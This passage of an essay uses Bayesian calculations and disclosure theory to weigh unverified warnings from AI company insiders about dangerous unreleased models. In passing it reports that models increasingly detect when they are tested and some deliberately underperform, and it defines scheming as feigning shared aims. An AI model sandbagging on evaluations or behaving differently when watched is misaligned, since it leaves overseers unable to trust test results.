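A small change to the example makes the condition fail. Suppose the speaker is an executive, and that developers without the capability are tempted to bluff about it, while developers that have it keep quiet unless they have results to point to. If the results exist, the executive still claims to have them with probability 0.5. If they don't exist, the executive makes the same claim with probability 0.5 when *H* is false and never when *H* is true. Hearing the claim now raises the probability of *E* slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25, but lowers the probability of *H* from 0.20 to 0.17. This is an instance of Fitelson's problem, because the claim is evidence that evidence for *H* exists but is also evidence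 against *H*.

Roche explains why his condition works using a theorem by Tomoji Shogenji, which separates the claim's two effects on the probability of *H*. The effect through the results raises the probability by about half a percentage point. The effect apart from the results, which comes from the link between bluffing and weakness, lowers it by about four points. Roche's condition guarantees that this second effect is never negative.

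Moretti mentions two more situations in which an expert's word should be treated with care, and both occur in disputes about AI. In one, a prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. A leading economist's announcement that share prices are about to fall may make them fall, so the announcement is evidence for the prediction whatever the economist knew. Moretti leaves out such cases and considers only claims in the natural sciences and mathematics. A claim that a model can break into a network is of that kind, but a prediction that the leading companies will race each other to build stronger models is not, because an executive who makes it may help to start the race.

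Some experts might speak up about a belief only after colleagues have challenged it with some evidence against it. When such an expert speaks, that is a mild sign that contrary evidence exists. Employees who take an argument to the press may do so because they are losing it inside the company, and the colleagues who disagree with them may have reasons that outsiders have not heard.

### How much one report is worth

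The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the report, there are two ways it could come about in each case. If *H* is true, the results exist with probability 0.8 and the employee then reports them with probability 0.5, or they don't exist and she reports them anyway:

*P*(*R*, given *H*) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

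*P*(*R*, given not *H*) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

The likelihood ratio is 0.42/0.14, or 3. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the outsider should multiply his odds by this number. A probability of 0.2 equals odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 0.43.

If the outsider had seen the results himself, the ratio would have been 0.8/0.1, or 8, and his probability for *H* would have risen to 0.67. The report is therefore much weaker evidence than the results themselves. It still more than doubles his probability for *H*, but *H* remains slightly more likely to be false than true.

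The most important number in the example is the false-report rate, the probability that an insider makes the claim when the results do not exist. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ratio would be about 6.8 and the outsider's probability would rise to about 0.63, close to what it would be if he had seen the results himself. If insiders were equally likely to make the claim with or without the results, the ratio would be 1 and his probability should stay at 0.2. Most arguments about whether to believe insiders are really about this rate, which depends largely on what the insiders stand to gain or lose.

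The strength of an insider's report depends on how much more likely she is to make it if the results exist than if they don't, not on how often insiders speak. Suppose most employees are too frightened to talk, so that only 5 percent would report real results and 1 percent would report imaginary ones. An employee is still five times as likely to speak if the results exist, so her report is as strong as it would be if those rates were 50 and 10 percent.

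The employee's report cannot be stronger evidence than the results themselves, however honest she is. Suppose the outsider learns that models without the capability would pass the test 40 percent of the time. The results would then have a likelihood ratio of only 2, and even a perfectly reliable report of them could raise his probability to at most 0.33. With the original reporting rates, it would rise to only 0.29. A report that describes the test helps him judge this limit. If the report says only that she is alarmed, he should use a lower ratio, because what alarmed her might not alarm him.

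The conclusion also depends heavily on how probable the outsider thought *H* was before the report. An outsider who gave *H* a probability of 0.02 should move to about 0.06 after the same report, and one who started at 0.5 should move to 0.75. These two outsiders can agree completely about the employee's reliability and still disagree about whether her company has a dangerous model, so someone who remains doubtful after hearing an insider may still think the insider is honest.

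### Many insiders and one set of results

People often find a warning more convincing when many insiders repeat it. This is reasonable at first, but further repetition may soon stop being a good reason for more confidence.

Suppose a second employee of the same company makes the same report about the same results. If her report were independent of the first, the outsider could multiply the two ratios, giving 9 and a probability of 0.69. But both employees are describing one set of results, so a misleading test would have misled them both. Even if neither would be influenced by the other in deciding whether to speak, the correct calculation is:

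*P*(both reports, given *H*) = 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.202

*P*(both reports, given not *H*) = 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.034

The ratio is about 5.9 and the probability is about 0.60. Adding employees brings the ratio closer to 8, the value of the results themselves, but never past it.

| Insiders reporting | All describe the same results | Each describes separate results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ratio 3, probability 0.43 | ratio 3, probability 0.43 |
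| 2 | ratio 5.9, probability 0.60 | ratio 9, probability 0.69 |
| 3 | ratio 7.5, probability 0.65 | ratio 27, probability 0.87 |
| 5 | ratio just under 8, probability 0.67 | ratio 243, probability 0.98 |

If five employees of an AI company report seeing the same unpublished test results, an outsider can be almost certain that the results exist. He can still doubt whether they show what the employees think they show. A sixth report of the same results wouldn't reduce that doubt, but a second test could, especially if a different team designed it.

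The figures for shared results are on the high side because they assume that each employee would invent or imagine the results independently, but colleagues talk to each other. If the second employee is only repeating what the first told her, or both are repeating the same rumour, the second report adds nothing and the ratio stays at 3.

The number of people who spoke to Axios makes it very unlikely that one disgruntled employee made everything up. But the number of sources is a poor measure of how much evidence there is about the models. That depends on how many separate tests the sources had in mind and how many of the sources had seen those tests. Two sources from different companies, each describing a failure in their own company's tests, might well provide more evidence than ten from one team.

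Outsiders can also count evidence twice when insiders state their conclusions as probabilities. Suppose two employees were 20 percent confident in a claim, saw the same results, and now each say they are 67 percent confident. The results multiplied each employee's odds by 8. An outsider who also began at 20 percent and trusts them should be 67 percent confident too. If he treated their opinions as separate pieces of evidence, he would multiply his odds by 8 twice and end up at 94 percent, far more confident than either employee.

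Some of the evidence that convinced an insider may be public. An employee who says she is 90 percent sure of a catastrophe may be relying mostly on arguments that an outsider read years ago and has already taken into account. Only the confidence she gained from what she saw inside the company is new information for him, so he needs to ask her how likely she thought a catastrophe was before she saw it.

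### Reaching agreement without showing the evidence

In the example so far, information has gone only from insiders to outsiders. If the two groups could talk at length, they might do much better, even if the insiders never showed anyone a test.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if each person has evidence the other has never seen. A prior is the probability a person starts with, and a posterior is the probability they have after taking account of their information. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

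The theorem describes where the two people must end up if their opinions are common knowledge, but not how they get there. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process that leads them there. One person states a probability, the other revises their own in response and states it, and they continue in turn. *Rational dialogues* (2023), in which the same two economists generalise this work, summarises their earlier result as showing that such an exchange always ends, with the two people in agreement.

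A stated probability can convey evidence, as the running example shows. Suppose the outsider has done a study of public models whose result is twice as likely if *H* is true as if it is false, for reasons unconnected with the company's tests. He and the employee both started at 0.2. His study has moved him to 0.33, and the internal results have moved her to 0.67. She tells him only that she is at 0.67. If he knows what kind of test the company ran, he knows that she would be at 0.67 with strong results and at about 0.05 without them, so he can infer that the results exist. He combines them with his own study, reaches 0.80 and tells her so. She can work out from this number what his study must have found, so she moves to 0.80 too, and they agree without either having shown the other any evidence.

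But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that the two people may repeat the same conflicting opinions for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. So an observer who sees two honest experts repeating themselves can't be sure they have stopped learning from each other, because each repetition may let the listener rule out something the speaker could have known.

They may also agree on a different number from the one they would reach by showing each other their evidence. For example, two people each toss a fair coin in private and are asked whether the coins match. Each says that the probability is one half. They agree at once and will go on agreeing, although they would know the answer if they showed each other the coins. The 1982 paper proves that such cases are rare. The example depends on both coins being exactly fair. If one coin came up heads 51 percent of the time, the person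 with the other coin would say 0.51 or 0.49, which would reveal how their own coin had landed.

These results depend on several assumptions, and disputes about AI violate most of them. If the assumptions held, a company could keep every test result confidential while its scientists stated their honest probabilities, and outsiders would soon believe almost exactly what they would have believed after reading the files.

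Aumann's proof requires the two people to have a common prior, and insiders and outsiders do not have one about AI. Many people joined these companies because they already expected very powerful AI to arrive soon, while many of their critics had expected the opposite for years. If the outsider doesn't know what the employee believed before she saw the results, he can't tell whether her 67 percent reflects strong results or her earlier belief. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) adds that the proof also requires the two people to have common knowledge that they share a prior and that each of them revises it by the standard rule.

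The people exchanging estimates must also be honest. In the process that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe, each person states the probability they actually believe. If someone exaggerates to be heard, or plays down a danger to protect a product, their stated probability no longer reflects their evidence, and the listener may draw exactly the wrong conclusion from it.

The third assumption, common knowledge of rationality, also fails. It requires that each person reasons correctly from the evidence, that each knows the other does, and so on. Some outsiders believe that people at AI companies have talked each other into a panic, some insiders believe that their critics are in denial, and each group knows what the other thinks of it. Even two perfectly rational people could not rely on each other's numbers if each suspected that the other was irrational.

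Another, more practical obstacle is that most outsiders never exchange views with insiders. A reader of a news article learns that anonymous employees are worried, but not how likely they think a disaster is, and she cannot tell them what she thinks.

An outsider can still overcome the lack of a common prior by asking insiders how much the results changed their estimates, instead of what their estimates are now. If the employee says that she was at 20 percent before the tests and is at 67 percent now, her odds have gone from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, which implies that she gives the results a likelihood ratio of 8. An outsider who started at 5 percent can apply the same ratio and move to about 30 percent. He has to trust her honesty and her judgement of what the results show, but he doesn't have to share her view of AI. Journalists and legislators could usefully ask insiders for both numbers, since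 the answers would reveal very little about the tests.

### Acting on a report without believing it

After one report, the outsider in the example gives *H* a probability of 0.43. He should suspend judgment about whether the company has a dangerous model, but a government official in the same position still has to decide what to do.

Feldman separates the two questions with a story about two travellers on their way to an important meeting. They come to a fork that is not on their map, and they have no way to find out which branch is right. Each may reasonably choose a branch, because standing still would be the worst choice, but neither can reasonably believe that the branch they chose is the right one.

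The official's decision also depends on the size of the possible losses. Suppose a precaution, such as delaying a release, causes a loss of 1 unit. It would avert a loss of 4 units if *H* is true and achieve nothing if *H* is false. On average, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of *H* is above 0.25, because the expected loss it averts is then greater than 1 unit. At the official's starting probability of 0.2, it would avert an expected loss of 0.8 units, so it would not be worth taking. After the report, it would avert an expected loss of about 1.7 units, which justifies taking it even though the danger still probably does not exist.

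Even a fairly unreliable report could have justified the precaution. Raising the official's probability from 0.2 to 0.25 takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, which allows a false-report rate of up to one in three with the other figures unchanged. The precaution can therefore be justified even if sceptics are right that insiders often raise false alarms. Their argument is much stronger against more burdensome measures. If the precaution meant a loss of 3 units instead of 1, it would be worth taking only at a probability above 0.75, and no number of insiders describing this one set of results could justify it.

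If a warning can justify action without anyone believing it, people who want a precaution for other reasons can get it by issuing warnings that nobody can check. For example, a company might call for a pause because a rival is ahead. If the official's threshold is too high, the person giving the warning can lower it by describing a bigger disaster. When the loss is 4,000 units instead of 4, a precaution costing 1 unit is worth taking at a probability of 0.00025. It seems that someone could get any precaution adopted with an unverifiable warning, as long as they described a large enough disaster.

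Warnings lose their value, or at least should, when people start to abuse them, contrary to what the first part of this objection assumes. Once people without results begin to issue warnings, the false-report rate rises. When it passes one in three, the warning no longer justifies the precaution. When it reaches one in two, the warning is worthless, because insiders are then as likely to make it without the results as with them. An official who tracks this rate cannot be made to keep taking precautions indefinitely, though the official may take some time to notice that it has changed. Honest insiders' warnings lose their value along with the dishonest ones.

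The size of the disaster is part of the insider's claim, and an outsider should not accept it more readily than the rest. It is easier to believe that a model can break into one company's network than that it can disable every power grid in the world. If the second loss is a thousand times larger but the official finds it a thousand times less probable, the expected loss is the same, and the insider gains nothing by claiming the larger loss. If the official already thought the larger disaster probable enough to justify the precaution, the warning did not extract the precaution, which was worth taking anyway.

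People are bad at telling a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance, and an insider can exploit this by describing an enormous loss. Officials can partly protect themselves by choosing precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, and by paying to see the evidence before choosing any other kind.

The example gives a rough value for seeing the evidence. If the official takes the precaution on the report alone, the expected gain is about 0.71 units. If she first checks whether the results exist, and takes the precaution only if they do, the expected gain rises to about 1.02, so seeing the results is worth about 0.3 units. At a false-report rate of one in three, where the precaution only just breaks even, seeing them is worth about 0.54. An official who suspects she is being manipulated therefore has more reason to ask for the evidence than one who mostly trusts the insider,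 and an insider who is bluffing will not want her to see it.

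## What insiders know that outsiders do not

The value of an insider's report depends on how much the insider has seen that outsiders have not. Buck works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems safe, so he is an outsider. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), he guessed that knowing everything an employee of one frontier developer learns would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

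### The crystal ball

Buck imagines two ways of learning more. In one, he learns from a crystal ball everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. In the other, he takes a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and learns what its employees normally learn. He asks how large *n* would have to be for him to have no preference, counting only information that would help make AI go well. He excludes the job's other advantages, such as early access to the newest models for his own research.

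The answer of 2.5 months is more like an exchange rate between two different kinds of information than a delay. It does not mean that outsiders find out in August what employees knew in mid-May. Outsiders never find out some of it, and the crystal ball would also show Buck what every other company had announced in the meantime, which an employee of one company would not know.

Buck says that he is not very sure of the figure and would like someone to survey this properly. It is close to the median view of the company staff he asked, though he does not say how many he asked. His own position makes the number smaller than it would be for most people, because he talks to researchers at frontier developers all the time. Those he knows through AI safety mostly tell him things their employers would not mind, and others occasionally let slip what sound like important trade secrets. A legislator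 without such friends would learn more from the job than Buck would, and less from a crystal ball that showed only what she would later hear, so her *n* would probably be much larger.

Buck thinks the most valuable things employees learn are about safety work. They know which alignment problems come up in current models and how the company deals with them. One example is character training, the stage at which a developer shapes a model's personality and values. Buck thinks the details could matter for judging whether a model might scheme (pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing others), and that companies publish very little about them. One reader disagreed in a reply, pointing out that OpenAI writes about the specification its models should follow and that Anthropic had worked on an open implementation of character training. Employees also see how their managers react to evidence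 of misalignment, which is not exactly secret but is hard to judge from outside.

Second, insiders learn what new models can do before outsiders do. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before the release, which fits Buck's figure. OpenAI kept the reasoning model o1 secret for even longer. By the spring of 2026, however, competition was making companies release most models soon after they finished testing them. Even when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, it published evaluation results a month after its staff began using the model.

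Buck gives the least weight to insiders' knowledge of algorithms and architecture. He thinks none of the publicly known changes in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, matter for understanding alignment. He also argues that companies have few important technical secrets, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, are not far behind closed ones. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before Google DeepMind published them.

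This is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Another of Buck's readers had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that far more information passes between the companies than from them to open-weight developers. The reader could not reconcile this with the small gap in performance, but suggested that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) might explain it. Buck acknowledges in a footnote that open-weight developers probably distil a good deal, so their models may perform well even though their methods are much further behind.

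### What insiders do not know

Employees do not see everything in their own company either. AI companies compartmentalise their work, and Buck estimates that being a technical employee closes "more than half" of the information gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. Employees mostly learn about other companies when everyone else does, although some companies are good at following rumours about their rivals.

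ChatGPT's success in November 2022 seems to have surprised even the people who built it. By Buck's dates, OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 about three months earlier, so some of its staff already knew of a much better model than the one in ChatGPT. Knowing what their models could do did not help them predict how the public would react. Later, employees of American AI companies were as surprised as most outsiders by the quality of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model.

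Working at a company may make some things harder to see. One of Buck's readers suggested that employees who believe their company has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it, just as established companies have dismissed start-up competitors they knew about as irrelevant. But another reader pointed out that employees often work on an idea years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Some of these ideas fail, but knowing about them is still a better guide to the future than reading social media posts. Employees can also run experiments, which an outsider could not do even with a copy of every internal document.

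### What companies do not disclose

Buck is one researcher describing his own position. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, describes the gap between developers and governments. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal evaluations. They keep much of this private, so officials sometimes lack evidence that would help them make decisions.

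Researchers have found that filtering training data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats, so an auditor who does not know what the developer filtered out has a harder time judging how dangerous the model might be. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for withholding information about training data, including security and intellectual property, but note that withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

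In many sciences, outsiders who can't see a laboratory's records can repeat its experiments, but they usually can't afford to repeat an AI company's. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They also say that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public.

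But the companies also lack answers to many of the questions outsiders have. Researchers inside and outside the companies often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and they cannot reliably train models to behave as intended. Even if the companies published every internal document, those documents would not prove whether the next model will be safe.

### Whether the gap is growing

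In May 2026 Buck expected the employees' advantage to shrink for a while as competition forced companies to release models faster. He thought this could reverse if one company pulled ahead, for instance because its AI was speeding up its own research. A company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release its best models. It might use them internally and sell weaker ones, or sell finished applications that reveal little about the underlying model. Outsiders might also stop hearing gossip.

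Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reasons were that a released model would help competitors, and that a company with limited computing power would gain more from using that power for research than for serving customers. The opposing argument was mostly about money. One start-up founder said secrecy was less likely than people think because the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue.

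Events in autumn 2026 partly bore out Buck's forecast. Mills's sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI confirmed on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. An outsider testing the best public models that month was therefore probably further behind insiders than she would have been in May.

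But the gap seems to have grown for a different reason from the one Buck gave. He had in mind a single company with a comfortable lead, whereas two competitors held models back at the same time and cited safety. Gossip has also continued, with more than two dozen people talking to Axios. Outsiders knew in November that these models existed and had seen some of the mathematics they produced, which is more than most of them knew about GPT-4 in the months before its release.

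Buck points out that two months of information covers more developments when progress is faster. If Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated, they would improve as much in 2.5 months as they previously had in five. Outsiders could therefore fall further behind even if companies released their models as quickly as before.

### What the private evidence is about

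Insiders use private evidence to support claims about what a model can do now, how fast AI will progress, and whether the result will be catastrophic. This evidence is strongest for claims about present capabilities and weakest for claims about catastrophe.

An employee can test whether a model is able to break into a computer network by giving it the task. If the model succeeds, the employee knows that it can. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to an insider's report that a model did something than to a claim that it can't.

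The speed of future progress is harder to observe. Insiders know how the next model is turning out and which ideas have recently failed, which probably helps them predict the next few months. Beyond that, progress depends on rivals' discoveries, the supply of chips and electricity, and whether today's methods keep working at a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who reviewed their work.

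Private evidence about the speed of AI progress can also be more reassuring than public evidence. Buck believes that OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success) on tasks with many steps would not be enough to produce massive gains. At least one outside researcher had published a scenario of very rapid progress that partly depended on such gains.

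Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on even more that no one has seen, including models that don't exist yet and how governments will respond to them. A small calculation shows how much strength the evidence can lose on the way. Take the test results from the earlier example, which have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability that a company has a dangerous model from 20 percent to 67 percent. Suppose an official thinks that there will be a catastrophe with probability 0.10 if the company has such a model and 0.04 if it does not, and that the results bear on catastrophe only by showing which is the case:

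*P*(catastrophe) before the results = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.052

*P*(catastrophe) after the results = 0.67 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.04 = 0.080

The probability of a dangerous model more than triples, but the probability of a catastrophe rises only from about 5 percent to 8 percent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Even proof that the model was dangerous could not raise the probability of a catastrophe above 10 percent.

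The same results would change the estimate of someone with different assumptions much more. If the official's adviser thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent with such a model and 1 percent without it, the results should raise her overall estimate from about 11 percent to 34 percent. The official and her adviser could accept every detail of the tests and still have very different estimates, because they disagree about what a dangerous model would lead to, which the tests did not measure.

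Economists' forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, which separated disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects. Most of the disagreement about the long-run economy was over what highly capable AI would do to it, and less was over how soon such AI would arrive. The survey was not about catastrophes, but if experts disagree this much about economic growth when they assume the same technology, seeing an unreleased model would probably not make them agree about human survival.

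Insiders do have an advantage in judging how the companies will behave, which is one part of the question about catastrophe. Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and employees of several companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who work for these executives are well placed to notice such things. Buck ranks this kind of knowledge among the most important that employees have, but warns that it is particularly hard to generalise from one company to another.

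### When insiders disagree

Mills's sources had seen the private evidence and still disagreed about whether to stop training, which suggests that the evidence does not settle how dangerous these models are.

Suppose one employee thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the problem of controlling the models is unfixable, another thinks the chance is 50 percent, and both then see the same evidence.

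| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Employee who began at 5% | Employee who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worthless) | 5% | 50% |
| 8 | 30% | 89% |
| 200 | 91% | 99.5% |

A ratio of 200 would leave both employees nearly certain, whatever they thought before. With a ratio of 8, one would still say the problem can probably be fixed and the other might well want to stop training, which is roughly the split Mills describes. The continuing disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt that the companies have overwhelming evidence either way.

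This reason is inconclusive because the employees may not have seen the same things. Mills's sources came from at least two companies, and each company limits what its employees can see. Outsiders would learn more from a split within one team that had run the same tests. Employees could also agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. One might oppose stopping only because she expects a competitor to continue.

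The companies' leaders have also drawn different conclusions about pace. Amodei delayed one training run. According to Inc. Russia, Pachocki, at OpenAI, proposed that the largest developers agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which further progress would require additional safety guarantees. Both want more caution, but delaying one model is a much smaller step than limiting the whole industry. Each man knows his own company's results far better than the other's, so they may differ partly because they have seen different evidence.

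The complaint that executives are out of touch is harder to explain by private information. By Buck's account, chief executives have more of it than their technical staff. If private information generally made people more alarmed, chief executives should be the most alarmed people at their companies. Perhaps the worst details do not reach them, or they have more to lose from a pause. The employees may also be wrong about what their executives privately think.

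### Whether insiders are more worried than outsiders

A defender of the insiders can reasonably reply that their disagreement does not matter much if the evidence has made all of them more worried. In the middle row of the table, the two employees disagree sharply, but the evidence has moved both of them a long way in the same direction. An outsider who trusts their reading of the evidence should move that way too, whatever the employees' final opinions are.

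The top row is also split, and the evidence has changed nobody's mind there. Outsiders need to know whether the insiders changed their minds. Buck reports that some employees he knows moderately changed their views on misalignment because of inside information, while others said it made little difference. He does not say whether those who changed became more or less worried, and he wrote six months before Mills's article.

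Comparing company staff with other experts is a less direct test, because people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to join an AI company. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, of whom 11 worked or had worked at frontier developers and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth in capabilities. Private evidence of faster progress could explain this difference, but so could people's choice of employer. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the sample may not be typical of either group.

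Karger and colleagues found much less of a divide in their survey, published in March 2026. They compared employees of AI companies with academic economists, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of about 2.5 percent, slightly above official projections. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each. If company staff had seen evidence of an imminent economic upheaval, their typical forecast did not reflect it.

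People can also become very worried without private evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines the possibility that AI will improve itself faster and faster. Its co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, but also the eminent academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Since academics take the same danger seriously, public arguments may account for much of the insiders' concern.

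The companies' leaders disagree with other experts more than their staff seem to. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. But the panel may have been too cautious about capabilities. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. If mathematicians confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's unreleased model helped to produce, AI will have substantially helped to solve one of these problems about 14 years before 2040. That would be a reason to take the leaders' forecasts of capability more seriously, though it would not show that they are right about the danger.

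## What secrecy and silence show

When AI company insiders warn of a danger without showing their evidence, outsiders can usually infer less from that silence than sceptics think. It can even be a sign that the danger is real. A sceptic can argue that insiders would show the evidence if they had it. Economists have worked out the strict conditions under which a listener can infer everything a speaker knows from their silence, but people who work at AI companies rarely meet them.

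### When silence gives the answer away

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has data about a product and earns more commission when the customer buys more. He can conceal any of the data but cannot falsify them, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration. If disclosure costs nothing and the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding data, the customer should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result about product warranties the same year.

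Economists call the process behind this result unravelling, and *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes its steps. The firm with the most favourable information discloses it. Listeners then know that any silent firm has less favourable information, so the firm with the next best has a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the worst.

Suppose an insider wants to convince an outsider that a model is dangerous, and the outsider knows that the insider has test results. The strength of the results is the probability of danger the outsider would assign after seeing them. Suppose also that every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

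1. If insiders in her position always kept quiet, he would assume the average, 50 percent. Those whose results would take him above 50 percent therefore do better to show them.
2. Once they do, silence means that the results lie between 0 and 50 percent, with an average of 25. Insiders with results above 25 percent now have a reason to show theirs.
3. Silence now implies an average of 12.5 percent, then 6.25, and so on towards zero.

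The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion when a company wants its model to look safe. If it could disclose its safety test results without any downside and doesn't, outsiders should assume that the tests went badly. By contrast, a missing test report counts against the danger if the person withholding it wants to raise the alarm.

The employees who told Axios they were alarmed may well have wanted the public to see the test results, but the results belong to the companies, which have products to sell. The sceptic's objection that insiders with evidence would show it treats employees and companies as one party. The objection is stronger against an executive who issues a warning and could also order the release of the tests.

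### Why people with good evidence stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. Managers then release only information good enough to pass a threshold. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the article, Zhu stresses that the cost alone produces this result.

In the example, suppose that showing the results harms the insider as much as raising the outsider's probability by 20 points would help her. At first only insiders with results above 70 percent show them, because 70 minus 20 is the 50 they could have had by keeping quiet. Silence then implies an average of 35 percent, so everyone above 55 shows their results too. The process now stops at 40 percent, where an insider ends up with 20 whether she shows her results or not, since the silent insiders' results also average 20 percent. The outsider can then infer from silence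 only that the results are below 40 percent. If the harm is equivalent to 50 points or more, nobody shows anything and the outsider learns nothing from silence.

Ronald Dye added a second exception in 1985, for listeners who don't know whether the speaker has any evidence. Suppose disclosure is free again but half of the insiders have no results. An insider with weak results can now keep quiet and pass for one who has none. The outsider should treat silence as equivalent to about 41 percent, and only insiders with stronger results will disclose them. If nine in ten insiders have results, the figure falls to about 24 percent.

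Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, describe a similar case in which the seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is poor says nothing, and the buyer cannot tell whether the silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI companies may often have inconclusive results, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. An outsider can narrow both exceptions by first asking a company which tests it ran and which gave a clear answer, and then asking what the answers were.

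Unravelling also requires the speaker to be able to prove what they know. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye 1986) defends this assumption for managers on the grounds that they learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. An employee at an AI company could similarly use test logs as proof, but she can't prove her feel for a model, so what she says about it may be cheap talk, a statement that she risks nothing by making and that nobody can check. Her failure to prove it shows very little, because she couldn't prove it even if it were true.

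The post on CLS Blue Sky Blog mainly discusses another exception, in which the speaker doesn't know what the audience wants to hear. A demonstration that a model can break into computer networks might impress a customer who buys security software and alarm an official who could restrict the company. If the company can't predict whose reaction will matter more, it may prefer to keep the demonstration private.

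Outside AI, too, sellers often fail to disclose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, examines why unravelling does not happen as one of its main questions. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. If unravelling had happened among restaurants, all but the dirtiest would already have been telling customers about their hygiene, and few would have had a reason to object.

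### What large companies disclose about AI

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what large companies tell the public about the risks of AI. They selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, and another 100 at random from the next 900. They searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk.

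Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of the risks. For the largest 1,000, Saeri and colleagues estimate the share at 62 percent (95 percent confidence interval 54 to 70). They conclude that outsiders "cannot distinguish" a company that manages its AI risks well without saying so from one that does not manage them at all. So many companies are silent that good and bad ones are probably mixed together, whereas if unravelling had worked, outsiders could have assumed that the silent ones were the worst. Saeri and colleagues also observe that companies gain little credit for disclosing AI risks and may attract criticism, a drawback of the kind Verrecchia had in mind.

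Saeri and colleagues emailed 178 companies to invite corrections and additions, but only 16 replied. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they seldom said which risk it addressed, so a reader could not judge whether it was adequate.

These figures don't measure how well companies manage AI risks, because a company can name a risk and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies when Saeri and colleagues drew it. The most similar companies in the sample are the 13 among the largest 100 that develop general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet and Meta. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI may discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment. It is hard to believe that the companies that didn't mention misalignment had never heard of it, so their silence is better evidence of what they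 choose to publish than of what they know.

### How much to infer from silence

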